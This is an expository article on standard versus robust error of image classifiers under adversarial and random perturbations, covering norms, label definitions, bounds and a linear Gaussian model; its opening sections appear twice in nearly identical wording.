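# Standard error and robust error in image classifiers under distribution shift

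## What the two errors measure and how to state the size of a perturbation

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Classifiers are usually judged by their standard error, which is the share of labelled test images, not used in training, that they get wrong. (This is unrelated to the standard error of a statistical estimate.) In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to a failure that standard error does not measure. Neural networks gave images different labels after changes too small for a person to see. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example. A classifier's robust error is the share of test images it gets wrong when an attacker may choose the most damaging change to each image, up to a stated size.

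A classifier's standard error and robust error can be very far apart. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.78% of the unchanged test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Its standard error was therefore about 5% and its robust error 100%. How alarming this gap is depends on what each error measures and how large a change of 8/255 is.

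### The errors in formulas

An image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three channels, so d = 3,072. Networks usually take photographs from ImageNet, a much larger benchmark, at 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528. In this section, x is the image, y is its label, f is the classifier and D is the test distribution, the source of the test images and their labels. A perturbation δ is a list of d numbers added to the image, either by an attacker or by chance.

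Two measures of the size of δ are common. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. An attacker under an ℓ2 limit can concentrate the entire perturbation in a few pixels, while one under an ℓ∞ limit can change every pixel, but none of them by much.

The four errors are then:

$$\text{standard error} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)\neq y\big]$$

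$$\text{robust error at radius } \rho = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\rho\big]$$

$$\text{noise error} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D,\; z\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+z)\neq y\big]$$

$$\text{shifted error} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x)\neq y\big]$$

In the noise error, z is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount with standard deviation σ to each of the d numbers. Other kinds of noise fit the same formula. In the shifted error, Q is a test distribution that differs from the training distribution, for example photographs taken in fog.

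The first two formulas are from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which calls the standard error "natural error". Instead of robust error, many papers report robust accuracy, which is 1 minus robust error. *Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues) reports that robust accuracy also appears as astuteness, adversarial accuracy, certified accuracy and even adversarial error rate, so it is worth checking whether a high number is good or bad.

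Robust error is never below standard error, because the attacker may choose δ = 0, and it never falls as ρ grows. Noise error is a special case of shifted error, because adding noise to every test image produces a new test distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) treat it that way in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Robust error is the largest shifted error an attacker can produce by moving each image at most ρ (a Wasserstein ball relaxes this to a limit on the average move). The worst change to an image depends on the classifier, so the Q that produces this error can't be fixed in advance. Noise error is at most the robust error at radius ρ plus the probability that the noise is longer than ρ. It can be lower than standard error if the noise corrects more predictions than it spoils.

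Worst-case and average error can favor different classifiers. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans, where imperfect equipment adds random noise. Training for low robust error might make the network robust to every small perturbation on 80% of the scans but leave it so fragile on the other 20% that random noise often changes the diagnosis. A hospital would do better with a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if an attacker could defeat it on many more scans. Robust error doesn't capture this advantage, because it counts an image as an error whether one perturbation in a billion fools the network or half of them do.

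### The gap as a count of near misses

Call the set of inputs on which the classifier gives the wrong label its error set. The distance to error of an image is the norm of the smallest perturbation that takes it into that set:

$$r(x,y) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

If the classifier already mislabels the image, the distance is zero.

Robust error at radius ρ counts an image exactly when r(x, y) ≤ ρ. (Strictly, at r = ρ the nearest error might lie just out of reach, but this changes the probability only if a noticeable share of images sits at precisely that distance.) The images it counts fall into two groups with no overlap: those the classifier mislabels as they stand, and those it labels correctly although an error lies within ρ. The first group is the standard error. Subtracting it leaves

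$$\text{robust error at } \rho - \text{standard error} = \Pr\big[f(x)=y \text{ and } r(x,y)\le\rho\big]$$

The left-hand side is the error gap. Zhang and colleagues call the right-hand side the boundary error and state the identity for two classes; *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) states it for any number of classes. The derivation uses no properties of neural networks, so the identity holds for every classifier and every norm.

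It follows that the curve of robust error against ρ is the cumulative distribution of the distances to error. Take ten test images with distances 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The classifier mislabels one of them as it stands, so its standard error is 10%. At radius 0.25 an attacker can also reach the images at 0.1 and 0.2, which brings robust error to 30%. Other radii work the same way:

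| Radius ρ | Images within ρ of an error | Robust error | Error gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 2 | 20% | 10 points |
| 0.25 | 3 | 30% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 40 points |
| 1.0 | 7 | 70% | 60 points |
| 2.0 | 10 | 100% | 90 points |

A single published robust error is one row of such a table. Only the radius differs between the second row and the last, not the classifier, so a gap between standard and robust error means very little unless its radius and norm are also given.

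The same ten distances can be summarized in other ways. Kielhöfer and colleagues count only the images that the network labels correctly, so at radius 0.25 the attacker succeeds on two images out of nine, or 22%. They then fix an acceptable share of failures and use the curve to find the corresponding radius, which they call the robustness margin. Another summary is the plain average of the distances, which here is 0.74. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, object that this average depends heavily on which images are in the test set, since even an ideal classifier must have boundaries somewhere and ambiguous images will lie near them. The same objection applies to the whole curve, though I expect less severely.

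## What the two errors measure and how to state the size of a perturbation

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The usual measure of a classifier is its standard error, the share of labelled images outside its training set that it gets wrong (this is unrelated to the standard error of an estimate in statistics). In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to a failure that standard error does not measure. They changed images too slightly for a person to see, and neural networks gave the changed images different labels. An image changed in this way is an adversarial example. A classifier's robust error is the share of test images it gets wrong when an attacker may choose the most damaging change to each image, up to a stated size.

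Standard error and robust error can differ greatly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.78% of the unchanged test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Its standard error was therefore about 5% and its robust error 100%. How alarming this is depends on what each error measures and how large a change of 8/255 is.

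### The errors in formulas

An image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three channels, so d = 3,072. Networks usually take images from ImageNet, a much larger benchmark, at 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528. Below, x is the image, y is its label, f is the classifier and D is the test distribution, the source of test images and their labels. A perturbation δ is another list of d numbers, added to the image by an attacker or by chance.

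Researchers commonly measure the size of δ in two ways. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any number in the list. An attacker under an ℓ2 limit can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels, while an attacker under an ℓ∞ limit can change every pixel, but none of them by much.

The four errors are then:

$$\text{standard error} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)\neq y\big]$$

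$$\text{robust error at radius } \rho = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\rho\big]$$

$$\text{noise error} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D,\; z\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+z)\neq y\big]$$

$$\text{shifted error} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x)\neq y\big]$$

In the noise error, z is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount with standard deviation σ to each of the d numbers. Other kinds of noise fit the same formula. In the shifted error, Q is a test distribution that differs from the training distribution, for example photographs taken in fog.

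The first two formulas are from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), where the standard error is called "natural error". Many papers instead report robust accuracy, which is 1 minus robust error. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, found robust accuracy also called astuteness, adversarial accuracy, certified accuracy and adversarial error rate, so it is worth checking whether a high number is good or bad.

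Robust error is never below standard error, because the attacker may choose δ = 0, and it never falls as ρ grows. Noise error is a special case of shifted error, because adding noise to every test image produces a new test distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) treat it this way in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Robust error is the largest shifted error an attacker can produce by moving each image at most ρ (a Wasserstein ball relaxes this to a limit on the average move). The worst change to an image depends on the classifier, so robust error isn't tied to any one Q fixed in advance. Noise error is at most the robust error at radius ρ plus the probability that the noise is longer than ρ. It can be lower than standard error if the noise corrects more predictions than it spoils.

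The difference between worst-case and average error affects which classifier one should prefer. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans, where imperfect equipment adds random noise. Training for low robust error might protect 80% of the scans against every small perturbation but leave the other 20% so fragile that random noise often changes the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if an attacker could defeat it on many more scans. Robust error doesn't measure this advantage, because it counts an image as an error whether one perturbation in a billion fools the network or half of them do.

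### The gap as a count of near misses

Call the set of inputs on which the classifier gives the wrong label its error set. The distance to error of an image is the norm of the smallest perturbation that takes it into that set:

$$r(x,y) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

If the classifier already mislabels the image, the distance is zero.

Robust error at radius ρ counts an image exactly when r(x, y) ≤ ρ. (Strictly, at r = ρ the nearest error might lie just out of reach, but this changes the probability only if a noticeable share of images sits at precisely that distance.) The images it counts fall into two groups with no overlap: those the classifier mislabels as they stand, and those it labels correctly although an error lies within ρ. The first group is the standard error. Subtracting it leaves

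$$\text{robust error at } \rho - \text{standard error} = \Pr\big[f(x)=y \text{ and } r(x,y)\le\rho\big]$$

The left-hand side is the error gap, and Zhang and colleagues call the right-hand side the boundary error. They state the identity for two classes, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) states it for any number of classes. The derivation uses no properties of neural networks, so the identity holds for every classifier and every norm.

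It follows that the curve of robust error against ρ is the cumulative distribution of the distances to error. Take ten test images with distances 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The classifier mislabels one of them as it stands, so its standard error is 10%. At radius 0.25 an attacker can also spoil the images at 0.1 and 0.2, which brings robust error to 30%. Other radii work the same way:

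| Radius ρ | Images within ρ of an error | Robust error | Error gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 2 | 20% | 10 points |
| 0.25 | 3 | 30% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 40 points |
| 1.0 | 7 | 70% | 60 points |
| 2.0 | 10 | 100% | 90 points |

A published robust error is usually measured at a single radius and norm. The same classifier can have a different robust error at another radius or norm, so a gap between standard and robust error carries very little information if the radius and norm are not given.

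The same ten distances can be summarized in other ways. Kielhöfer and colleagues count only the images that the network labels correctly, so at radius 0.25 the attacker succeeds on two images out of nine, or 22%. They then choose an acceptable share of failures and use the curve to find the corresponding radius, which they call the robustness margin. Another summary is the average of the distances, here 0.74. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, object that this average depends on which images are in the test set, since even a perfect classifier has boundaries and some images will lie close to them. The same objection applies to robust error.

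A small gap between the two errors doesn't always mean the classifier is good, either. Suppose the classifier gets worse and mislabels the images at 0.1 and 0.2 even without a perturbation. Standard error rises to 30%, robust error at 0.25 stays at 30%, and the gap falls to zero.

### How long a perturbation is

Noise and attacks are hard to compare directly because σ describes each number in the list, while ρ describes the whole image. The squared length of Gaussian noise is a sum of d squares that average σ² each, so the length is typically close to σ√d, the effective radius of the noise. In high dimensions, almost all draws have a length near this radius, which *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes as a "thin shell". With σ = 0.1, the length is 5.54 on CIFAR-10, give or take about 0.07, and about 39 on ImageNet, with the same spread.

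An ℓ∞ budget converts to an ℓ2 length with the same factor, √d. If every number in the list moves by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 length is (8/255)√d, and no perturbation within the budget is longer. An ℓ2 ball of radius ρ contains every perturbation whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ρ/√d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) gives the general version for norms between the two.

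| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224 by 224 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1: typical ℓ2 length | 5.5 | 39 |
| ℓ∞ budget of 8/255: greatest ℓ2 length | 1.7 | 12 |
| ℓ2 radius of 0.5: largest ℓ∞ budget that fits inside | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |

So the perturbations that took the network of Salvatore and colleagues from 94.78% to 0% were less than a third as long as ordinary noise. The noise is seven times as long on ImageNet, at 39, because the images have more colour values, but each value still moves by about 0.1. A uniform mid-grey image has length 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet, and the noise is a fifth of that in both cases. The noise is also spread over many directions, so it moves the image only about σ, or 0.1, along any single direction chosen in advance, however large d is.

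Clipping and rescaling can change these figures. Noise pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1, and clipping them back into range shortens the perturbation, as *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) points out. The figure of 5.5 is the length before clipping. Many researchers also rescale images before the network receives them. *SORA* (2026), for instance, subtracts the training mean and divides by the training standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 0.25 in raw pixel values becomes 1 after rescaling.

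The symbols ε and ρ have different meanings in different papers. Most papers use ε for the radius written here as ρ, and if they use ρ at all, it means something else. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), ρ is the average distance to a change of label. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024), it is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses ρ for how far a whole distribution may shift and ε for changes to single images. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) uses ρ for a bound on a network's mean squared error under noise, with a chosen probability. Work on new ImageNet test sets uses ρ for "effective robustness", a difference between accuracies. The term "effective radius" has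 no fixed meaning either. Salvatore and colleagues use it for the root mean square of the radii of an ellipsoid.

### Which label counts as wrong

The definition of robust error compares the label of the perturbed image with y, the label of the original. That is a choice. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by what the classifier's answer on a perturbed image x′ has to differ from. Write c for the true labelling, the one a perfect judge would give:

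- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier has changed its answer, right or wrong.
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier fails to recover the label of the original image.
- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the perturbed image itself.

The formulas above follow the corrupted-instance reading, as do most published robust accuracies, mainly because it is convenient. Wang and colleagues note that true labels for perturbed images are usually unavailable, so the error-region version can't be measured, and that a network that always gives the same wrong answer would get a perfect score for prediction change.

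The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions can give different numbers only when the classifier mislabels some images before any perturbation. For a correctly labelled image, the two conditions are identical. The prediction-change figure is therefore at least the error gap and at most the robust error. On the ten images at radius 0.25, it is 30% if some perturbation within that radius changes the label the classifier gives the mislabelled image, and 20% otherwise.

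Error region parts from corrupted instance when a perturbation within ρ can change the true label, and then the disagreement can be total. Zhang and colleagues have a toy problem that shows it. Inputs are points spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between stripes of width ρ, so that every point lies within ρ of a stripe with the other label. Compare the classifier that knows the stripes with one that answers "positive" everywhere:

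| | Knows the stripes | Always "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard error | 0% | 50% |
| Prediction change within ρ | 100% | 0% |
| Corrupted instance (robust error) | 100% | 50% |
| Error region | 0% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues give the standard and robust errors; the other two rows follow from the same stripes. A classifier that is always correct has a robust error of 100%, which is higher than the constant classifier's. Under the error-region definition, the always-correct classifier has the lower error. Diochnos and colleagues regard this as a reason to prefer that definition, even if the error region has to be estimated by other means. They also found cases where the usual definitions make a classifier look more robust than it is. In one, the inputs are random strings of bits, and both the truth and the classifier are rules of the form "yes if all of these bits are 1". If the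 true rule involves 5 bits and the learned rule 100, their formulas show that changing the prediction takes about 50 flips on average, while at most 6 flips are enough to produce a real mistake.

For photographs, the question is whether ρ is small enough to leave the true label unchanged. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) relies on the observation that the usual radii are much smaller than the distance between images of different classes. This is some evidence that labels don't change, but not proof, because the boundary between two classes can be much closer to an image than the nearest photograph of the other class. Inspecting the perturbed images is probably better evidence. In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), adversarial changes of 16/255 to CIFAR-10 images were barely detectable, while at 30/255 the class was severely altered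 and hard to recognise. Corrupted instance and error region should therefore nearly agree on CIFAR-10 at the usual 8/255. Some evaluations use larger perturbations. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) includes CIFAR-10 results at 32/255, where it is no longer clear that a changed prediction is a mistake. The safe radius also varies with the data. For the greyscale tissue images of TissueMNIST, *SORA* cuts the budget to 3/255 to avoid accidentally changing true labels.

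Noise requires the same assumption, and Ford and colleagues explicitly assume that a noisy image has the same correct label as the clean one. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, writes that the literature often confuses the readings and that separating them resolves some apparent contradictions.

### Attacks bound robust error from below, proofs from above

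A measured robust error is nearly always a bound, because nobody can try every perturbation in a ball of 3,072 dimensions. An attack is an algorithm that searches the ball for a perturbation that makes the classifier fail. If it finds one, the image counts towards robust error, but if it doesn't, a better search might still succeed. The share of images on which the attack succeeds, including those already mislabelled, is therefore a lower bound on robust error. Papers usually express this as an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues do for their results from AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. Their robust accuracy of 0% is the true value for those test images, because the attacks succeeded on essentially every image and robust error cannot exceed 100%. Even random noise can serve as a weak attack, since a mislabelled noisy copy of an image shows that there is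 an error at least as close to the image as that copy.

A proof gives each correctly classified image a certified radius within which the prediction cannot change, so the true distance to error is at least that large. Images with a certified radius above ρ cannot count towards robust error at ρ, so the share of all other images is an upper bound on that error. The certified radius tends to be smaller than the true distance. Kielhöfer and colleagues remark that the exact distance is hard to determine, so in practice people often settle for a lower bound.

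In the ten-image example, robust error at radius 0.25 is 30%. If an attack finds only perturbations 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, it reaches the image at distance 0.1 with a perturbation of 0.15 but needs 0.3 for the image at 0.2, so it gives a lower bound of 20%. If a proof certifies 60% of each true distance, the image at 0.3 gets a certified radius of only 0.18, and the upper bound is 40%. The gap between the two bounds comes entirely from the attack and the proof, so a stronger attack or a tighter proof would narrow it without any change to the classifier.

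The two bounds must concern the same classifier. In randomized smoothing, a method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, the certified radius applies to the vote, not to the network that classifies each copy. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) uses separate symbols for the two. Attacking the network alone doesn't show how tight the certificate is. Both bounds are also measured on a finite sample of test images. With 10,000 images and a robust error near 30%, sampling adds an uncertainty of about half a percentage point, which is usually much less than the gap between the bounds.

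## A linear classifier on two Gaussian classes

For a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes, standard error, robust error and noise error all have exact formulas, so we can calculate them without an attack or a proof to bound them. In this model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. An image x with label y is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance σ²I, so each of its d numbers varies independently around the class mean with standard deviation σ. Noise added afterwards has a separate standard deviation, τ. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the image, w·x, and predicts the label from its sign.

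### The three errors

For an image with label 1, the score has a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The classifier is wrong when this score is negative, and by symmetry it is wrong equally often on images with label −1. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, then

$$\text{standard error} = \Phi\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

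A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. An attacker with radius ρ can push the score towards the wrong sign by at most ρ‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of w, the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm 1. This amount is the same for every image, so it comes straight off the margin:

$$\text{robust error at radius } \rho = \Phi\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu-\rho\|w\|_*}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Random noise leaves the average score alone but spreads the scores out, because its variance τ² adds to the variance σ² of the class:

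$$\text{noise error} = \Phi\left(-\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,\|w\|_2}\right)$$

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives the robust formula for any norm and any covariance matrix. If the attack is bounded in the ℓ2 norm, the dual norm is also ℓ2, and w = μ minimizes all three errors. The errors are then Φ(−‖μ‖/σ), Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ρ)/σ) and Φ(−‖μ‖/√(σ² + τ²)). *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that for every classifier on this data there is a linear one whose standard error and ℓ2 robust error are both at least as low.

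### A worst-case length of 0.27 and a random length of 29

Take d = 3,072, as on CIFAR-10, with σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 2.326. The formulas give these errors for w = μ:

| Perturbation | Length | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1.0% |
| Worst case | 0.27 | 2.0% |
| Random noise, τ = 0.53 | about 29 | 2.0% |
| Random noise, τ = 0.018 | about 1 | 1.0% |
| Worst case | 1 | 9.2% |
| Random noise, τ = 1.44 | about 80 | 9.2% |
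| Worst case | 2.326 | 50% |

The length of the noise is its effective radius, τ√d. To double the error, random noise has to be 108 times as long as a worst-case perturbation. Noise of length 1 raises the error by a thousandth of a percentage point, while a worst-case perturbation of the same length raises it by eight points. In the last row, the attacker can bring the two class means together, so the classifier does no better than guessing. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, point out that this happens when the perturbation is half as long as the distance between the means. Noise of any length leaves the error below 50%.

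This difference arises because only the component of a perturbation along w changes the score. The attacker puts the perturbation's full length along w. Noise of length 29 typically has a component of only about 0.53 in that direction, and half the time that component moves the score toward the correct class. For scale, an image in this model has length about 55, and the class means are 4.65 apart.

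No classifier has a lower standard error on this data than this one, or a lower robust error at any ℓ2 radius up to 2.326. Even so, a worst-case change of length 0.27 to each image, which has length 55, doubles its error. A classifier can therefore be as good as possible and still be much more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than to random ones.

### The √d ratio

Suppose the standard error is Φ(−a) and we want to raise it to Φ(−b). A worst-case perturbation needs length σ(a − b), and noise needs an effective radius of σ√d·√(a²/b² − 1). The second divided by the first is

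$$\sqrt d\cdot\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{\frac{a+b}{a-b}}$$

In the example, the factor after √d is 1.95 for a rise to 2% and 1.44 for a rise to 9.2%. This factor doesn't depend on d, so the ratio grows as √d for a given rise in error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) has a similar result for linear regression on Gaussian data, where the effect of random perturbations, unlike that of worst-case ones, vanishes as d grows.

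A version of this result holds for single images and doesn't need Gaussian classes. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* compares the length of the shortest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's answer with the length at which noise in a random direction changes it with probability ε. For ε below 1/12, the second length is between √d/√(2 ln(2/ε)) and √d/√(1 − 12ε) times the first. With ε = 1% and d = 3,072, these bounds are 17 and 59. The actual ratio is close to √d/2.326, or 24, because the part of the noise along w is nearly normal and a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.326 standard deviations 1% of the time.

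The same work also tests a linear classifier on real data, training it to tell handwritten 4s from 5s in MNIST, with every image scaled to length 1. The shortest perturbation that changed the classifier's answer averaged 0.08 in length. Noise with a 1% chance of changing the answer averaged 0.97, about 12 times as long. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and √784/2.326 is also about 12. Handwritten digits are far from spherical Gaussian distributions, so this match is decent evidence that the ratio comes from the classifier being linear.

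### Why ℓ∞ perturbations bring in the ℓ1 norm

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker's best choice is to move every number in the image by the full ρ, in whichever direction hurts, so the i-th number contributes ρ|wᵢ|. The total change in the score is ρ times the sum of the |wᵢ|, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. The robust error is then

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma}\left[\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\|w\|_2}-\rho\,\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right]\right)$$

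The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1 if all the weight is on one pixel and √d if the weights are equal in size. Keep σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 2.326, so that standard error stays at 1% whatever the dimension, and let the attacker change each number by 0.01:

| Dimension d | Robust error, μ spread evenly | Robust error, μ in one coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 3,072 | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 150,528 | 94% | 1.0% |

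In the middle column, the signal per pixel weakens as d grows, while the attacker's budget per pixel stays at 0.01. At 150,528 dimensions the signal is only 0.006 per pixel, so the attacker can more than cancel it. Higher dimension alone doesn't give the attacker this advantage. If every pixel had the same signal s regardless of d, the margin would be (s − ρ)√d, and robust error would fall with dimension as long as ρ was smaller than s.

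Dan and colleagues give an example of two problems with the same lowest possible standard error but very different lowest possible robust errors. Both have σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 6, so the lowest possible standard error is about one in a billion. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 6/√d, or about 0.11 for d = 3,072. When μ lies along a single coordinate, the lowest possible robust error is still only about two in a billion. When μ is spread evenly across all coordinates, the attacker can cancel it completely, and no classifier has a robust error below 50%.

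### Robust error as standard error with moved means

Against a linear classifier, the most damaging perturbation is the same for every image of a class, so the attacker in effect moves the whole class. Dan and colleagues use this idea to get a bound for all classifiers, linear or not. Let μ′ be any point within ρ of μ. Then

$$\text{robust error at } \rho \text{ with means } \pm\mu \;\ge\; \text{standard error with means } \pm\mu'$$

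To prove this, suppose an attacker adds μ′ − μ to every image with label 1 and subtracts it from every image with label −1. These perturbations are within the limit, and the perturbed images have the distribution with means ±μ′. An attacker who chooses a separate perturbation for each image can cause at least as much error.

The bound is highest when the moved means are as close together as the limit allows, at ±m, where m is the point within ρ of μ that has the smallest ℓ2 length. Every classifier has a standard error of at least Φ(−‖m‖₂/σ) with means ±m, so every classifier has a robust error of at least that value with means ±μ. The linear classifier with w = m reaches this bound. The best robust classifier for the original means is therefore the best standard classifier for the means ±m. Dan and colleagues take this result in simplified form from *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness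 from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019).

Under an ℓ2 limit, m points in the same direction as μ but is shorter by ρ. The weights therefore keep their direction, and the same classifier is best at every radius. The 9.2% in the worked example equals the standard error for two classes with means of length 1.326.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each coordinate of μ moves towards zero by ρ and stops if it gets there. Bhagoji and colleagues observe that features smaller than the budget disappear, although they were useful for standard classification. Suppose d = 3,072 and σ = 1, the first coordinate of μ is 2, and the other 3,071 are 0.0214 each, which again makes ‖μ‖ equal to 2.326. With a budget of 0.03, the best robust classifier ignores everything except the first coordinate:

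| Weights | Standard error | Robust error at 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w = μ | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| First coordinate only | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The classifier with w = μ has an error gap of 6.3 points, most of which comes from features that help classify unperturbed images. Whether to drop those features depends on whether one expects an attacker.

Unequal class sizes also make the classifier with the lowest standard error differ from the one with the lowest robust error, even under an ℓ2 limit. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best threshold for the score shifts to favour the larger class as ρ grows. In their example, σ = 1, ‖μ‖ = 1, the radius is 0.5 and the smaller class contains 20% of the images. Their formulas give the best standard classifier a standard error of 11.2% and a robust error of 20.8%, and the best robust classifier a standard error of 13.7% and a robust error of 18.6%.

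### Changing the inputs without making the task harder

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, use uniform instead of Gaussian data to separate standard error from robust error. Each image is a list of d numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if the first number is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A classifier that uses this rule has a standard error of 0. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ρ, an attacker succeeds only if the first number is within ρ of 1/2, so the robust error is 2ρ, or 6.3% when ρ is 8/255.

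Now apply an invertible map that rearranges the cube. It sends the half in which the first number is above 1/2 to the half in which the sum of all the numbers is above d/2, and sends the other half to the remainder. Each image keeps its label. Since the map can be undone, the lowest possible standard error is still 0, and the classifier that achieves it compares the sum with d/2. (This is not the shifted error of a fixed classifier, because the classifier changes along with the inputs.)

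The attacker can now change the sum by dρ, by moving every number a little. If the rearranged images are still spread evenly over the cube, the sum has a standard deviation of only √(d/12). Ding and colleagues derive

$$\text{robust error} \ge 1-\frac{1}{4d\rho^2}$$

which tends to 1 as d grows. For d = 3,072 and ρ = 8/255 the bound is 92%, and the true value is much closer to 100%: the attacker can move the sum by 96, which is six standard deviations. So the lowest standard error is zero before and after the map, while the robust error of the classifier that achieves it goes from 6.3% to nearly 100%. Answering "1" for every image would have a robust error of 50%.

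### What these models leave out

Because the Gaussian classes overlap, every classifier in the worked example has a robust error of at least 9.2% at radius 1. Classes of real images seem to overlap much less. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. If two images with different labels are within 2ρ of each other, an attacker can turn both into the same image, and any classifier must get one of them wrong. Matching up such pairs gives a minimum robust error for those images. Under ℓ∞ limits, the classes were so well separated that the minimum was uninformative. Under ℓ2 limits, networks trained for robustness had errors above the minimum, and the difference grew with the radius, so overlap doesn't account for all of their robust error. The minimum depends on the sample, though, and a larger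 one might contain closer pairs.

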